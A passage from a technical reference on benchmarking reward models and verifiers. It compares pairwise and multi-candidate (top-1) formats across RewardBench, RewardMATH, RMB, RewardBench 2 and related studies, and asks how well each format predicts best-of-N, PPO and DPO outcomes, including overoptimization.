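| Comparison | Cost in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All eight verifiers | 8.9 | 2.5 to 15.3 |
| Only those answering immediately | 10.3 | 3.8 to 16.7 |
| Only those reasoning first | 4.5 | −1.9 to 10.9 |
| All eight, one fixed split into two halves | 4.8 | −2.8 to 12.3 |
| 26 verifier settings | 8.4 | 2.0 to 13.6 |

Weng and Huang designed the selection analysis after seeing each model's accuracy, but they fixed its rules before computing any selection results. They also tested selection across two sets of videos. They lost 8.9 points when they chose on the second set, Vinoground, and tested on the first, and 3.6 points when they did the reverse.

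Neither kind of distractor is inherently better. When the distractors were denials, the verifier chosen using denials got 81.9% right, while those chosen using changed details averaged 55.8%. The argument for using changed details is that they more closely resemble the mistakes a video model makes. Of 100 wrong answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, annotators classed 73 as errors of detail, 3 as denials and 24 as something else.

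The best-of-five results support this. The first of the five answers was correct for 44.0% of videos, and a perfect verifier would have reached about 72%. Choosing with Qwen gained 9 to 10 points over the first answer, while choosing with InternVL gained 4 to 5. Weng and Huang put the gap between the two at 5.0 or 5.5 points, depending on how they counted the unclear answers, with intervals from 1.3 to 8.7 and from 1.8 to 9.2. An evaluator who had selected the verifier on denials would have chosen InternVL and lost about half of the improvement Qwen gave.

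However, the test using distractors with changed details identified the best verifier but not the full order. Molmo came second on that test, just ahead of GLM, but last at choosing among five answers. Each kind of distractor ordered four of the six pairs of verifiers the same way as the best-of-five results. With only four verifiers, we can't infer much about how the two tests would compare in general. A single model also wrote all the answers, and it belongs to the same family as the winning verifier, which could have helped or hurt that verifier.

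The distractor can also change a verifier's judgment of the same video. On the real videos, reasoning before answering lowered accuracy by 23.5 points for Qwen and 22.9 for InternVL when the distractor was a denial, but made no significant difference when it changed a detail. Weng and Huang examined 54 videos on which Qwen rejected the denial when answering immediately but accepted it after reasoning. On 36 of them, Qwen chose the correct answer after reasoning, in both orders, when the distractor changed a detail instead. In the eight cases where Weng and Huang read both explanations, one explanation located the event and the other denied that it had happened.

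### Hard for which scorer?

An evaluator can find hard distractors by running a scorer on many wrong answers and keeping those it rates highest. The objection is that this biases the test against that scorer. Cai and colleagues point out that difficulty depends on the current state of the network, so the same distractor can be hard in one training run and easy in another. They also found that some distractors were hard for more queries than chance would predict, so difficulty also depends partly on the distractor itself.

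A made-up example shows how large the bias can be. Scorers A and B each rate ten of the same 100 wrong answers above the correct one, and three of those ten are the same for both. Each has a pairwise accuracy of 90% on a randomly chosen distractor. If the evaluator uses only the ten that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 70%. Combining both scorers' mistakes gives 17 distractors. Each scorer ranks the correct answer above seven of them, or 41%, so the comparison between A and B is fair. But a third scorer that also makes ten mistakes, six of them among these 17, would score 65% and look much better than either.

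One solution is to exclude the scorers that helped choose the distractors from the comparison. This is awkward if they are the best ones available, and the comparison still favors scorers whose mistakes differ from those of the excluded scorers. Another solution is to give every scorer the same large pool and measure top-1 accuracy. This tests each scorer against the wrong answer it rates highest, so the evaluator does not have to choose one in advance. The drawback is that every scorer has to rate the whole pool.

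Weng and Huang avoided the problem by writing their distractors according to fixed rules, such as swapping "fully visible" and "partly hidden", so no model chose among the alternatives. They recommend testing a verifier on the errors it will face. An evaluator can do this by sampling wrong answers from the model the verifier will check and keeping the kinds of mistake in their natural proportions. Some of these distractors will be harder for one scorer than another, but that difference will also affect how well the scorers do in use. When Weng and Huang weighted denials and changed details by how often the video model made each mistake, selecting on the weighted score gained 7.5 points over selecting on denials alone, with an interval from 2.5 to 12.2.

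A small sample of distractors drawn in their natural proportions may miss a rare mistake. A mistake that makes up 1% of wrong answers has only a 3% chance of being among three distractors, but a 63% chance of being among 100. If the scorer rates that mistake highly, best-of-100 will often select it. The proportions can also change with each new version of the language model. Reinforcement learning against a reward model makes the mistakes that the reward model overrates more common.

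## What happened when reward-model benchmarks added more wrong answers?

RewardBench made pairwise comparisons the standard format in 2024. By mid-2025, three newer benchmarks tested the correct answer against two to nine wrong ones at once. Scores fell sharply on all three, but each benchmark also changed the questions or the answers, so the longer lists explain only part of the drop.

### From pairs to lists

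Lambert and colleagues assembled RewardBench mostly from existing test sets. Its four main sections contain 2,985 questions on chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Coding questions pair working code with a version that has a bug, and math questions pair a solution written by a person with a wrong one from a language model. Lambert and colleagues reasoned that a good reward model should always prefer an answer that is better for a reason anyone can check. They tested over 80 models, and the best, ArmoRM, scored 89.0% overall and 97.3% on reasoning.

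Kim and colleagues criticized the math pairs for relying on a single comparison and also for differences in how the solutions were written. People often skip steps that language models write out, so a scorer can tell a person's solution from a model's without checking the math. Their own benchmark, RewardMATH, has nine wrong solutions to each problem, drawn from several language models. According to *AceMath* (2024), a paper on math models that used both benchmarks, GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions. Kim and colleagues tested prompted judges as well as trained reward models.

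For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built pairs and lists from the same material. They added lists because a reward model's job is to reward good responses, and pairwise comparisons test that only indirectly. They took about 3,200 questions, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Fourteen language models answered the questions, and GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5. A pair consists of two responses with different ratings, no more than 2.5 points apart. A list has one winner and at least two responses with lower ratings. Lists are scored by top-1 accuracy, the share of lists in which the reward model ranks the winner first. RMB has over 17,000 pairs and about 3,800 lists of varying length, and the team tested 19 reward models on it.

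Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in 2025 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. Nearly all of its 1,865 questions have one correct answer and three wrong ones. They chose four candidates mainly because random guessing scores lower with four than with two. About 70% of the questions came from chatbot users and were previously unpublished, and the answers come mostly from a pool of 20 language models. The method for producing wrong answers varies by subject. For precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checks which responses comply. For math, the most common answer among many attempts counts as correct, and a person then checks every item. The final score is the simple average across six subjects. Malik and colleagues tested over 100 models.

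### How much of the drop comes from the format?

*AceMath* describes scores above 95% on RewardBench's math pairs as saturated, and reports that most reward models score around 30% or lower on RewardMATH. Suppose a scorer still wins 95% of its comparisons when it faces nine wrong solutions instead of one. By the limits derived earlier, its top-1 accuracy would be at least 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 55%. It would be 63% if every problem were equally hard, and about 76% if scores followed the normal model. The change in format alone therefore accounts for at most 40 points of the 65-point gap between the benchmarks, and more likely 20 to 30.

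The rest must come from lower accuracy on individual comparisons. Under the normal model, 30% accuracy among ten candidates corresponds to about 73% on pairs, so the new solutions would have lowered this scorer's accuracy by 22 points even in a pairwise test.

The rewritten correct solutions are a likely cause. *AceMath* notes that people usually write shorter and less detailed solutions than language models do. A scorer could therefore do well on the old pairs just by rating terse solutions higher. GPT-4's rewriting removes that cue but may introduce another, because GPT-4 wrote every correct solution and other models wrote many of the wrong ones.

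Prompted judges did worst on RewardMATH, where the rule for ties affects their scores. Kim and colleagues had each judge rate the solutions separately. Apart from the GPT-4 family, most judges scored close to zero because they gave all the solutions the same rating, which counts as a failure. RewardBench 2 divides the credit among tied answers, so a judge that gives every answer the same rating scores 25% there instead of zero. Malik and colleagues also tried showing judges all four answers at once, and reported whichever method gave the judge a higher score.

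Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The table shows four reward models that appear in both Lambert and colleagues' results and a comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). The two middle columns show what a model would score if its pairwise accuracy stayed equal to its RewardBench score and only the number of wrong answers changed.

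| Reward model | RewardBench | Lowest possible among four | Normal model, among four | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 89.0% | 67.0% | 76% | 66.5% |
| FsfairX | 83.6% | 50.8% | 67% | 62.9% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.6% | 44.8% | 63% | 58.1% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 81.4% | 44.2% | 63% | 45.5% |

Under the normal model, two extra wrong answers would lower these models' scores by 13 to 18 points. Their scores actually fell by 21 to 36 points, so the extra answers may explain more than half of each drop, though only slightly more than half for Starling. This estimate is rough because the two benchmarks cover different subjects and weight them differently.

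New questions and harder wrong answers presumably explain the rest. For the factual questions, Malik and colleagues got some wrong answers by instructing language models to make subtle errors, and others by collecting mistakes the models made unprompted. Reward models had more trouble with the unprompted mistakes.

Wang and colleagues provide a cleaner estimate of the effect of format by reporting one reward model's accuracy on RMB with two candidates and with three. When a second wrong answer from the same source was added, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 68.2% on helpfulness and from 74.5% to 62.5% on harmlessness. The normal model predicts 69% and 61%, so these drops of about 12 points are close to what the change in format alone should produce.

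### Did the models change places?

The reversal that Kim and colleagues found between RewardBench and RewardMATH may be due to the new solutions rather than the longer lists. RMB is more useful for judging the effect of list length because its pairs and lists share the same questions and the same pool of responses.

On helpfulness, the two formats ranked the 19 models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. On harmlessness, the correlation was only 0.65. These are some of the harmlessness results:

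| Scorer | Pairs | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| ArmoRM | 66.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.1% | 29.9% |
| Skywork critic, 70B | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| Skywork critic, 8B | 57.8% | 57.8% |

The last two rows look wrong. A scorer gets the same result on pairs and lists if it ranks the correct answer above every wrong answer on some questions and below all of them on the others, but two models are unlikely to both have results that match to three decimal places. On helpfulness, the same two models lost 11 and 12 points from pairs to lists. Zhou and colleagues take the harmlessness results as a sign of these models' potential, but an error in the table seems more likely. Without the two models, the rank correlation on harmlessness rises from 0.65 to 0.91, so most of the apparent disagreement between the formats comes from these two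 doubtful rows.

Some reversals still look real. Claude leads Eurus by 7 points on pairs but trails it by 2.5 on lists. Among the other 17 models, Claude falls from fourth place to tenth. Gemini and ArmoRM are almost equal on pairs but 20 points apart on lists.

Claude and Gemini are prompted judges, which compare two responses at a time and pass a list only if they choose the winner in every comparison. On harmlessness, judges lost an average of 22 points between pairs and lists, while models that assign a score lost 16. On helpfulness, the figures were 19 and 17. This may be because a scoring model uses the same score for the winner throughout a list, so its mistakes tend to fall on the same lists. A judge makes each comparison separately, which may scatter its mistakes over more lists. Zhou and colleagues also note that judges sometimes give neutral verdicts on harmful requests because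 of their own safety rules.

These comparisons are less certain because the lists vary in length. If every list had two wrong answers, a scorer that gets 76.4% of its pairwise comparisons right would pass at least 52.8% of the lists. Claude passed 51.8%, so some lists must be longer or contain harder comparisons than the pairs do.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that lists distinguish models better, because the scores are further apart. On helpfulness, the standard deviation across models was 12.1 points for lists and 7.6 for pairs. Some of the extra spread is arithmetic. If all questions are equally hard, two scorers with 80% and 70% on pairs get 64% and 49% against two wrong answers, so the gap grows from 10 points to 15 without any new information about which is better. RMB also has about a fifth as many helpfulness lists as pairs, which makes the list scores less precise.

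RMGAP, the benchmark by Zhou and Li, gives a cleaner comparison because its lists are all the same length. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, such as a terse legal definition and a chatty explanation for teenagers. A language model wrote a prompt to suit each response, so every response is correct for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A scorer that ignored the prompt and, for example, always preferred the longest response would get exactly 25% when choosing among four responses and 50% when choosing between two. A scorer therefore can't do well on style alone, which Kim and colleagues complained was possible on RewardBench.

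Zhou and Li tested 24 combinations of model and scoring method, and the top two swapped places between formats. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97% to 69.77%, while a much larger language model, asked to rank all four responses, had the highest top-1 accuracy, 49.27% to 49.16%. These gaps are too small to matter. When Zhou and Li reworded the prompts, the larger model gave the same ranking for all three wordings only 16% of the time.

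### Do the new scores predict results in use?

All three benchmarks with longer lists come with evidence that their scores predict how useful a reward model is. For RMB, Zhou and colleagues had each reward model choose among five responses to questions from other benchmarks, then compared the models' ranking on this task with their ranking on RMB. Lists generally predicted the results better than pairs did, and the original RewardBench predicted them poorly. However, they left out the judges, and their main results include only eight other models. With eight models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so small differences between correlations mean little.

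Kim and colleagues report that RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimizing a language model against each reward model, while RewardBench scores correlated weakly. Reward models with higher RewardMATH scores also suffered less from overoptimization in best-of-N selection. These results may partly reflect general mathematical ability. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) tested eight language models and found a correlation of 0.83 between their performance on the MATH test set and their RewardMATH scores.

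Malik and colleagues ran the largest test. They had a language model write 16 responses to each question from seven benchmarks, then used 113 reward models to choose among them. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average results of their choices. Malik and colleagues used a weaker language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger ones gave so many correct answers that the choice of reward model made less difference.

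The correlation of 0.87 partly reflects how widely the reward models differed in quality. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 of their reward models, including three they made deliberately bad by training them on reversed preferences. The correlation comes to 0.92 across all 17, but 0.66 without those three. A developer choosing between several decent reward models should expect something closer to the lower figure. The 0.87 also describes only the four-candidate score, so it doesn't show that scoring with four candidates predicts better than scoring with two.

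They also used these 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Language model after training |
|---|---|---|
| 9 with a related base model and similar training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
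| 5 with a different base model or different training prompts | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |

The benchmark identified the three bad reward models but did not help choose among the nine good ones, which all gave almost the same result. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9%, barely improved the language model. It was built on a different base model from the language model being trained, and Malik and colleagues found that this mattered more than the benchmark score. They advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the top scorer itself.

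### What newer benchmarks use

Researchers still use pairs as well as lists. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on legal questions, uses pairs as its main measure and shows each pair to judges in both orders. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a November paper on training judges, tests them on the original RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another set of pairs. Many other papers use both formats. For example, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on RewardBench 2 alongside RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

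Scores on RewardBench 2 have risen since its release. The best model in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 77.2%. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues reported 85.0% for a judge that works through a written evaluation procedure and consults rubrics and checking tools as needed, and 86.0% when it also had extra material for individual questions. A far smaller reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1%. Under the normal model, 85% among four candidates corresponds to about 93% on pairs, so three wrong answers still leave more room for improvement than one would, though less than when the benchmark was released.

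RM-Bench shows that pairs can also be difficult when the wrong answers are well chosen. Its wrong answers are sometimes more polished than the correct ones, so a scorer that rewards style will pick them. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 75.3% among four candidates on RewardBench 2. On RM-Bench's hardest pairs, where guessing would score 50%, it scored only 42.1%, according to figures in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). The best of the later Skywork models scores 93.5% on the same pairs.

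## Which format better predicts how a reward model performs in use?

For best-of-N, tests with several varied wrong answers have predicted results better than tests with a single pair. For reinforcement learning, accuracy averaged over many pairs has predicted results slightly better than top-1 accuracy, but neither predicts them reliably. Most of the evidence comes from three studies published in 2024 and 2025, which disagree about how much the extra wrong answers help.

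### The highest-scoring wrong answers

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring answer, so a wrong answer matters only if it outscores every correct answer in the sample. Suppose 1% of a language model's answers to a question are wrong but outscore every correct one. Best-of-N then returns a wrong answer whenever the sample includes at least one of them. The chance that N samples include none is $0.99^N$, which is 53% for 64 samples and 0.003% for 1,024.

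These answers barely affect pairwise accuracy. Suppose the language model is right 20% of the time, and scorer S ranks the correct answers above all the wrong ones except for that 1%. Its pairwise accuracy is then 79/80, or 98.8%. Scorer T looks much worse, with a pairwise accuracy of 90%, because it ranks half of the correct answers above every wrong one but the other half above only 80% of the wrong ones.

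| Measure | Scorer S | Scorer T |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 98.8% | 90% |
| Top-1 accuracy, nine distractors | 89% | 57% |
| Best-of-4 | 57% | 48% |
| Best-of-16 | 83% | 82% |
| Best-of-64 | 53% | 99.9% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 0.003% | 100% |

Top-1 accuracy with nine random distractors also ranks S above T, even though T does better in best-of-N when N is large. One reason is that nine wrong answers seldom include one of the rare ones that S overrates. The other is that the test uses one randomly chosen correct answer, while best-of-N succeeds if any correct answer comes first. T's low scores for some correct answers therefore reduce its test accuracy a lot but hardly affect its best-of-N performance.

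Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for best-of-N when there are no ties. If a share p of the samples is correct, the probability of returning a correct answer is

$$P_N = N\,p\,E\left[H(Y)^{N-1}\right],$$

where Y is the score of a random correct answer and H(Y) is the share of all samples that score below it. Each of the N samples is correct with probability p, and a correct one comes first if it outscores the other N − 1. Only one sample can come first, so the N probabilities add up. The formula resembles the $E[U^K]$ of top-1 accuracy, but H counts correct answers as well as wrong ones, and losing to another correct answer does no harm because that answer has its own term in the sum.

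As N grows, $P_N$ approaches the share of the very highest-scoring answers that are correct, which is zero for S and 100% for T. In *ROC-N-Reroll*, Dorner and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result with ROC curves. The shape of a verifier's curve on a question determines its best-of-N accuracy there, and results for small N generally can't predict those for large N. Iyengar's best-of-N forecasts are consistent with this, as they were no better than extending a fitted curve.

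Scorer S also shows how overoptimization happens. Its success rate rises to 83% at about 14 samples because drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct. After that, the rate falls because more samples also make it more likely that one is an overrated wrong answer. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier showed the same rise and fall.

### What a low pairwise error guarantees

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, work out how badly best-of-N can do when all we know is the scorer's pairwise error, ε. This is roughly the share of pairs of ordinary responses that the scorer and the true preferences order differently. They measure quality by *win rate*, the chance that a response is truly better than a fresh one from the original language model. Compared with a better language model that we would like to match,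 best-of-N loses at most about

$$N\,\varepsilon\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \text{shortfall}(N),$$

apart from a constant factor. The shortfall is the part of the better model's output that N samples from the original model are unlikely to reach, and it shrinks as N grows.

The first term grows with N because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as in ordinary sampling. If the responses the scorer gets wrong are rare but score highly, best-of-N can multiply the error by N. With ε at 1%, N times ε is 0.04 for four samples and 0.64 for 64. At 100 samples it reaches 1, the largest possible loss, so the limit no longer guarantees anything.

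Sriraman and Block also prove that every selection method has cases where the loss is about this large, even with the best N. This is a worst case, and a much higher pairwise error can be harmless, as with scorer T. But their result means that 99% pairwise accuracy alone doesn't justify choosing among hundreds of answers.

One simple proposed way to stop the loss from growing with N is to pick at random from the top-scoring 1/M of the samples instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. For scorer S with M = 5, the top fifth of a large sample would contain about 19 correct answers for every overrated wrong one, so a random pick would be right 95% of the time, even with 1,024 samples.

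### Sixteen tests of fourteen reward models

The most direct comparison of the two formats is *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), from the group that built RewardMATH. The paper gave 14 public reward models 16 tests, all based on the 500 math problems of MATH500. Nine of the models score a whole solution, and five score each step. The paper then checked which tests best predicted how the reward models performed in use with two language models, MetaMath-Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B.

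Their main outcome was the *degree of overoptimization*, γ. For each problem, they sampled up to 1,024 solutions and let the reward model choose. They fitted one curve, f, to the true accuracy of the chosen solutions as N increased, and another, g, to the reward model's own scores. Then

$$\gamma = \frac{\int |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int f(x)\,dx}, \qquad x = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}}.$$

The variable x measures how far selection moves the answers from ordinary sampling. If the two curves coincide, γ is 0. With MetaMath, γ ranged from 0.42 for the best reward model to 0.99 for the worst. Measuring γ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so a test that predicts it from fewer scores would be useful.

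Kim and colleagues report the squared correlation, r², between test scores and γ. An r² of 1 means a straight line fits the results perfectly, and 0 means it explains none of the variation. With MetaMath, r² was 0.820 when the test used one wrong solution drawn at random from a pool of language models, 0.915 when it used three and 0.936 when it used nine. But r² was only 0.214 when the three wrong solutions were a short, a detailed and a formatted version of the same GPT-4o answer.

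Tests with three versions of one mistake were much worse at predicting overoptimization than tests with a single random mistake. Repetition may not be the only reason, because the source of the wrong answers also changed. Tests with one wrong answer from a single model had an r² between 0.50 and 0.75, depending on the model, compared with 0.820 for a random mix of models.

The pairs in the style of RewardBench, whose wrong solutions came from a version of GPT-4 without preference training, were the worst predictor, with an r² of 0.032. The human-written correct solutions averaged 219 tokens (word pieces), while GPT-4o's step-by-step versions averaged 407. When Kim and colleagues substituted the longer versions, one small reward model's score fell from 95.1% to 20.2%, so it had probably been choosing the shorter solution.

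The table compares six of the tests on three outcomes. The figures are r², first for MetaMath and then for Llama 3. Those for best-of-64 and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, are derived from the scores Kim and colleagues list for each reward model. The wrong answers always come from a random mix of models.

| Test | Overoptimization | Best-of-64 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 1 wrong | 0.82 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.62 |
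| 1 correct, 3 wrong, top-1 | 0.92 / 0.74 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.74 / 0.70 |
| 1 correct, 9 wrong, top-1 | 0.94 / 0.80 | 0.94 / 0.87 | 0.67 / 0.68 |
| 1 correct, 9 wrong, all-pairs | 0.85 / 0.64 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.69 |
| 3 correct, 3 wrong, top-1 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.74 / 0.78 |
| 3 correct, 3 wrong, all-pairs | 0.89 / 0.71 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.82 |

(With three correct answers, "top-1" means that all three must outscore all the wrong ones.)

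The two rows with nine wrong answers use the same scores, so they differ only in how the results are combined. Averaging nine pairs predicts overoptimization hardly better than using one pair, while top-1 accuracy is clearly better. For best-of-64, averaging gives nearly all of the benefit. The difference may be because γ covers samples of up to 1,024, where rare overrated answers do more damage.

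For PPO, by contrast, increasing the number of wrong answers from one to nine did not consistently improve prediction. All-pairs accuracy predicted better than top-1 accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.09, and the best test had three correct answers and used all nine pairs. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO needs a stable training signal more than a strictly correct ranking. This fits the earlier point that such algorithms use every answer's score.

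### How far to trust these correlations

With only 14 reward models, the uncertainty is large. The r² of 0.820 with one wrong answer has an approximate 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.94, and the r² of 0.936 with nine has an interval of 0.81 to 0.98. The intervals overlap, but the comparison is more precise than this overlap implies because both formats were tested on the same reward models. Without the two strongest reward models, which lie far from the rest, r² falls to 0.66 with one wrong answer and 0.88 with nine, so the advantage of using nine doesn't depend on those two models.

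Kim and colleagues repeated the tests with one and three wrong answers using different random draws, and r² changed by only 0.001. The choice of wrong answers therefore had little effect, but the results might differ with 14 other reward models.

A second problem is that the tests and the main outcomes share the same 500 problems, so a reward model that happens to handle those problems well will do well on both. But shared problems can't explain the improvement, because it also appeared when Kim and colleagues ran best-of-64 on 390 different problems from Chinese college entrance exams. There, going from one wrong answer to nine raised r² from 0.67 to 0.83 for MetaMath and from 0.80 to 0.93 for Llama 3.

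The PPO results are the weakest part of the evidence. Kim and colleagues were able to train with only ten reward models for MetaMath and nine for Llama 3. The trained MetaMath models solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the problems, each with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The true ranking of the reward models is therefore uncertain, and a difference in r² of 0.03 means very little.

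The test with three correct and three wrong answers was also extended to code and safety, using nine reward models. On code, it predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. On safety, its rank correlation with those results was above 0.6, but its r² was not statistically significant, and RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the results.

### Ten reward models with deliberate errors

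In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller benefit from extra answers. They trained ten reward models from the same base, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the source of true preferences and the other nine as imperfect copies. This gives 90 pairings in which the true preferences are known exactly, but the pairings are far from independent because they reuse the same ten models.

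For each pairing, Wen and colleagues optimized Llama 3 8B once with the copy and once with the true reward model, then measured how much of the possible improvement the copy achieved. Across pairings, they calculated the rank correlation between this measure and the copies' accuracy.

| Test | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses per question | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Five responses per question | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
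| RewardBench's original pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |

Going from two responses to five raised the correlations by only 0.02 to 0.03, less than the uncertainty in the two-response figures. It also cut the uncertainty by more than half, which is a clearer benefit. Measures that concentrate on the top of the list did no better than accuracy. Mean reciprocal rank, for example, had a correlation of 0.650 with the best-of-N results. RewardBench's original pairs predicted best-of-N results better than the five new responses did, so the choice of responses mattered more there than their number.

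Five responses also cost more to label than two. Wen and colleagues simulated noisy human judgments and compared tests that used the same number of comparisons. For best-of-N, more responses to fewer questions worked better, although with a small budget the benefit faded quickly. For PPO, more responses gave no significant advantage. In their conference slides, they recommend more responses without mentioning this exception.

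They also varied the quality of the responses in each pair. Best-of-N results were easiest to predict from pairs with one middling and one poor response, and PPO results from pairs with one good and one middling response. Their explanation is that PPO, which they ran without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, changes the responses more than best-of-N does, so the reward model has to judge mostly good responses.

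The way they made the reward models may explain why extra responses helped so little. Reversing labels at random mainly changes the amount of error in a reward model, not the kind. Under the normal model described earlier, scorers that differ only in amount of error rank in the same order on pairs and lists. Kim and colleagues' reward models came from different developers, were trained on different data and in some cases scored individual steps, so they probably had more varied weaknesses.

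Even so, reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different degrees of overoptimization in Wen and colleagues' experiment. With one reward model as the ground truth, true quality hardly declined as N increased, while with another it fell noticeably for nearly every copy.

### Human votes after training

In the third study, Frick and colleagues had people judge the final language models. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs of responses with votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The other contains questions with checkable answers, such as math and coding problems, and 32 responses to each question.

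Frick and colleagues used the 32 responses to draw *best-of-K curves*, where K is the number of responses to choose from (called N elsewhere in this reference). Each curve shows how often the reward model's first choice is correct as K rises from 1 to 32. They summarized each curve by its highest point, its final point and its average squared distance from perfect selection. On a set of Python problems, many curves rose and then fell, so overoptimization occurred with only 32 responses.

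Frick and colleagues then used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 responses. The highest-scoring response became the "chosen" response, and one at a random rank became the "rejected" response. They trained on these pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that makes the chosen responses more likely without generating new ones during training. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models with one another and with three models that had not received this training.

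The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, with 95% intervals of about 10 points either way. The original Llama 3.1 8B was rated 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. Pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. It rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

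On the questions with checkable answers, pairwise accuracy and AUC predicted the ratings better than summaries of the best-of-K curves. Math was the most useful subject for predicting them. By contrast, InternLM2-7B-Reward got only 44% of the coding pairs right, yet one of the best models was trained with it. RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the ratings.

These results also come from very few reward models. With nine models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. PPE's best predictor also had two advantages over the best-of-K curves, because it used pairs instead of lists and human votes instead of correctness. Only the comparison within the checkable questions separates the effect of format from the effect of human votes, and the difference there was smaller.

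The choice of DPO also matters because it trains on a fixed set of responses, so the language model has little chance to find new answers that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues say that best-of-K scores may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

### Where the three studies agree

All three found that how well a test predicts performance depends only partly on the number of wrong answers. Kim and colleagues and Wen and colleagues found that the source of the responses mattered at least as much, as it did for the video verifiers described earlier.

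In these studies, extra wrong answers also helped more with predicting best-of-N results than with predicting training results. Kim and colleagues found a large benefit for best-of-N and a mixed one for PPO. Wen and colleagues found a benefit only for best-of-N when comparing at equal cost. In PPE, pairwise measures predicted training results better than measures of the top choice did.

The two studies disagree about the size of the benefit for best-of-N. Kim and colleagues found an r² for best-of-64 of 0.83 with one wrong answer and 0.94 with nine, equivalent to correlations of 0.91 and 0.97. Wen and colleagues found a smaller increase, from 0.635 to 0.656. The studies used different kinds of correlation, and math has a clear right answer, while general preferences often do not. Choosing among reward models from different developers is closer to Kim and colleagues' experiment, at least for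 math.

PPE measured different uses of reward models than Kim and colleagues did, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether pairs or lists are better. PPE did not test how well its scores predict best-of-N on other questions. For training, Kim and colleagues too found that averaging over pairs worked slightly better than requiring the correct answer to beat every wrong one.

### Tests on newer models

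More recent studies have found weaker links between accuracy and the results of training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as a proxy for true quality. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even though the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 varied widely.

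They explain this by looking at which errors affect training. An algorithm of this kind makes an answer more likely only if it scores above the average for the language model's answers. If a reward model ranks a bad answer above a better one but gives both a below-average score, training won't favor the bad answer. Errors on answers that the language model almost never writes also have little effect. Some errors can even help. When a mediocre answer is much more common than an excellent one, training can get stuck on the mediocre answer, and scoring the mediocre answer too low avoids this.

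Shang and colleagues therefore changed the definition of accuracy. A question counts as a success if every worse answer scores below the preferred answer's score or the language model's average score, whichever is higher. This usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations were still below 0.4. The new definition suits general preferences, where the preferred answer may be mediocre. It suits math less well, because scoring a correct solution below average is a serious error even if every wrong solution also scores below average.

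*R-Align* (2026) reports similarly low correlations, from 0.22 to 0.38, for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. On one benchmark, their accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, so accuracy barely distinguished them. On the same benchmark, a score that also checked whether the written reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.947 with training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests personal preferences, reports that its scores had rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Correlations were lower for two older benchmarks.

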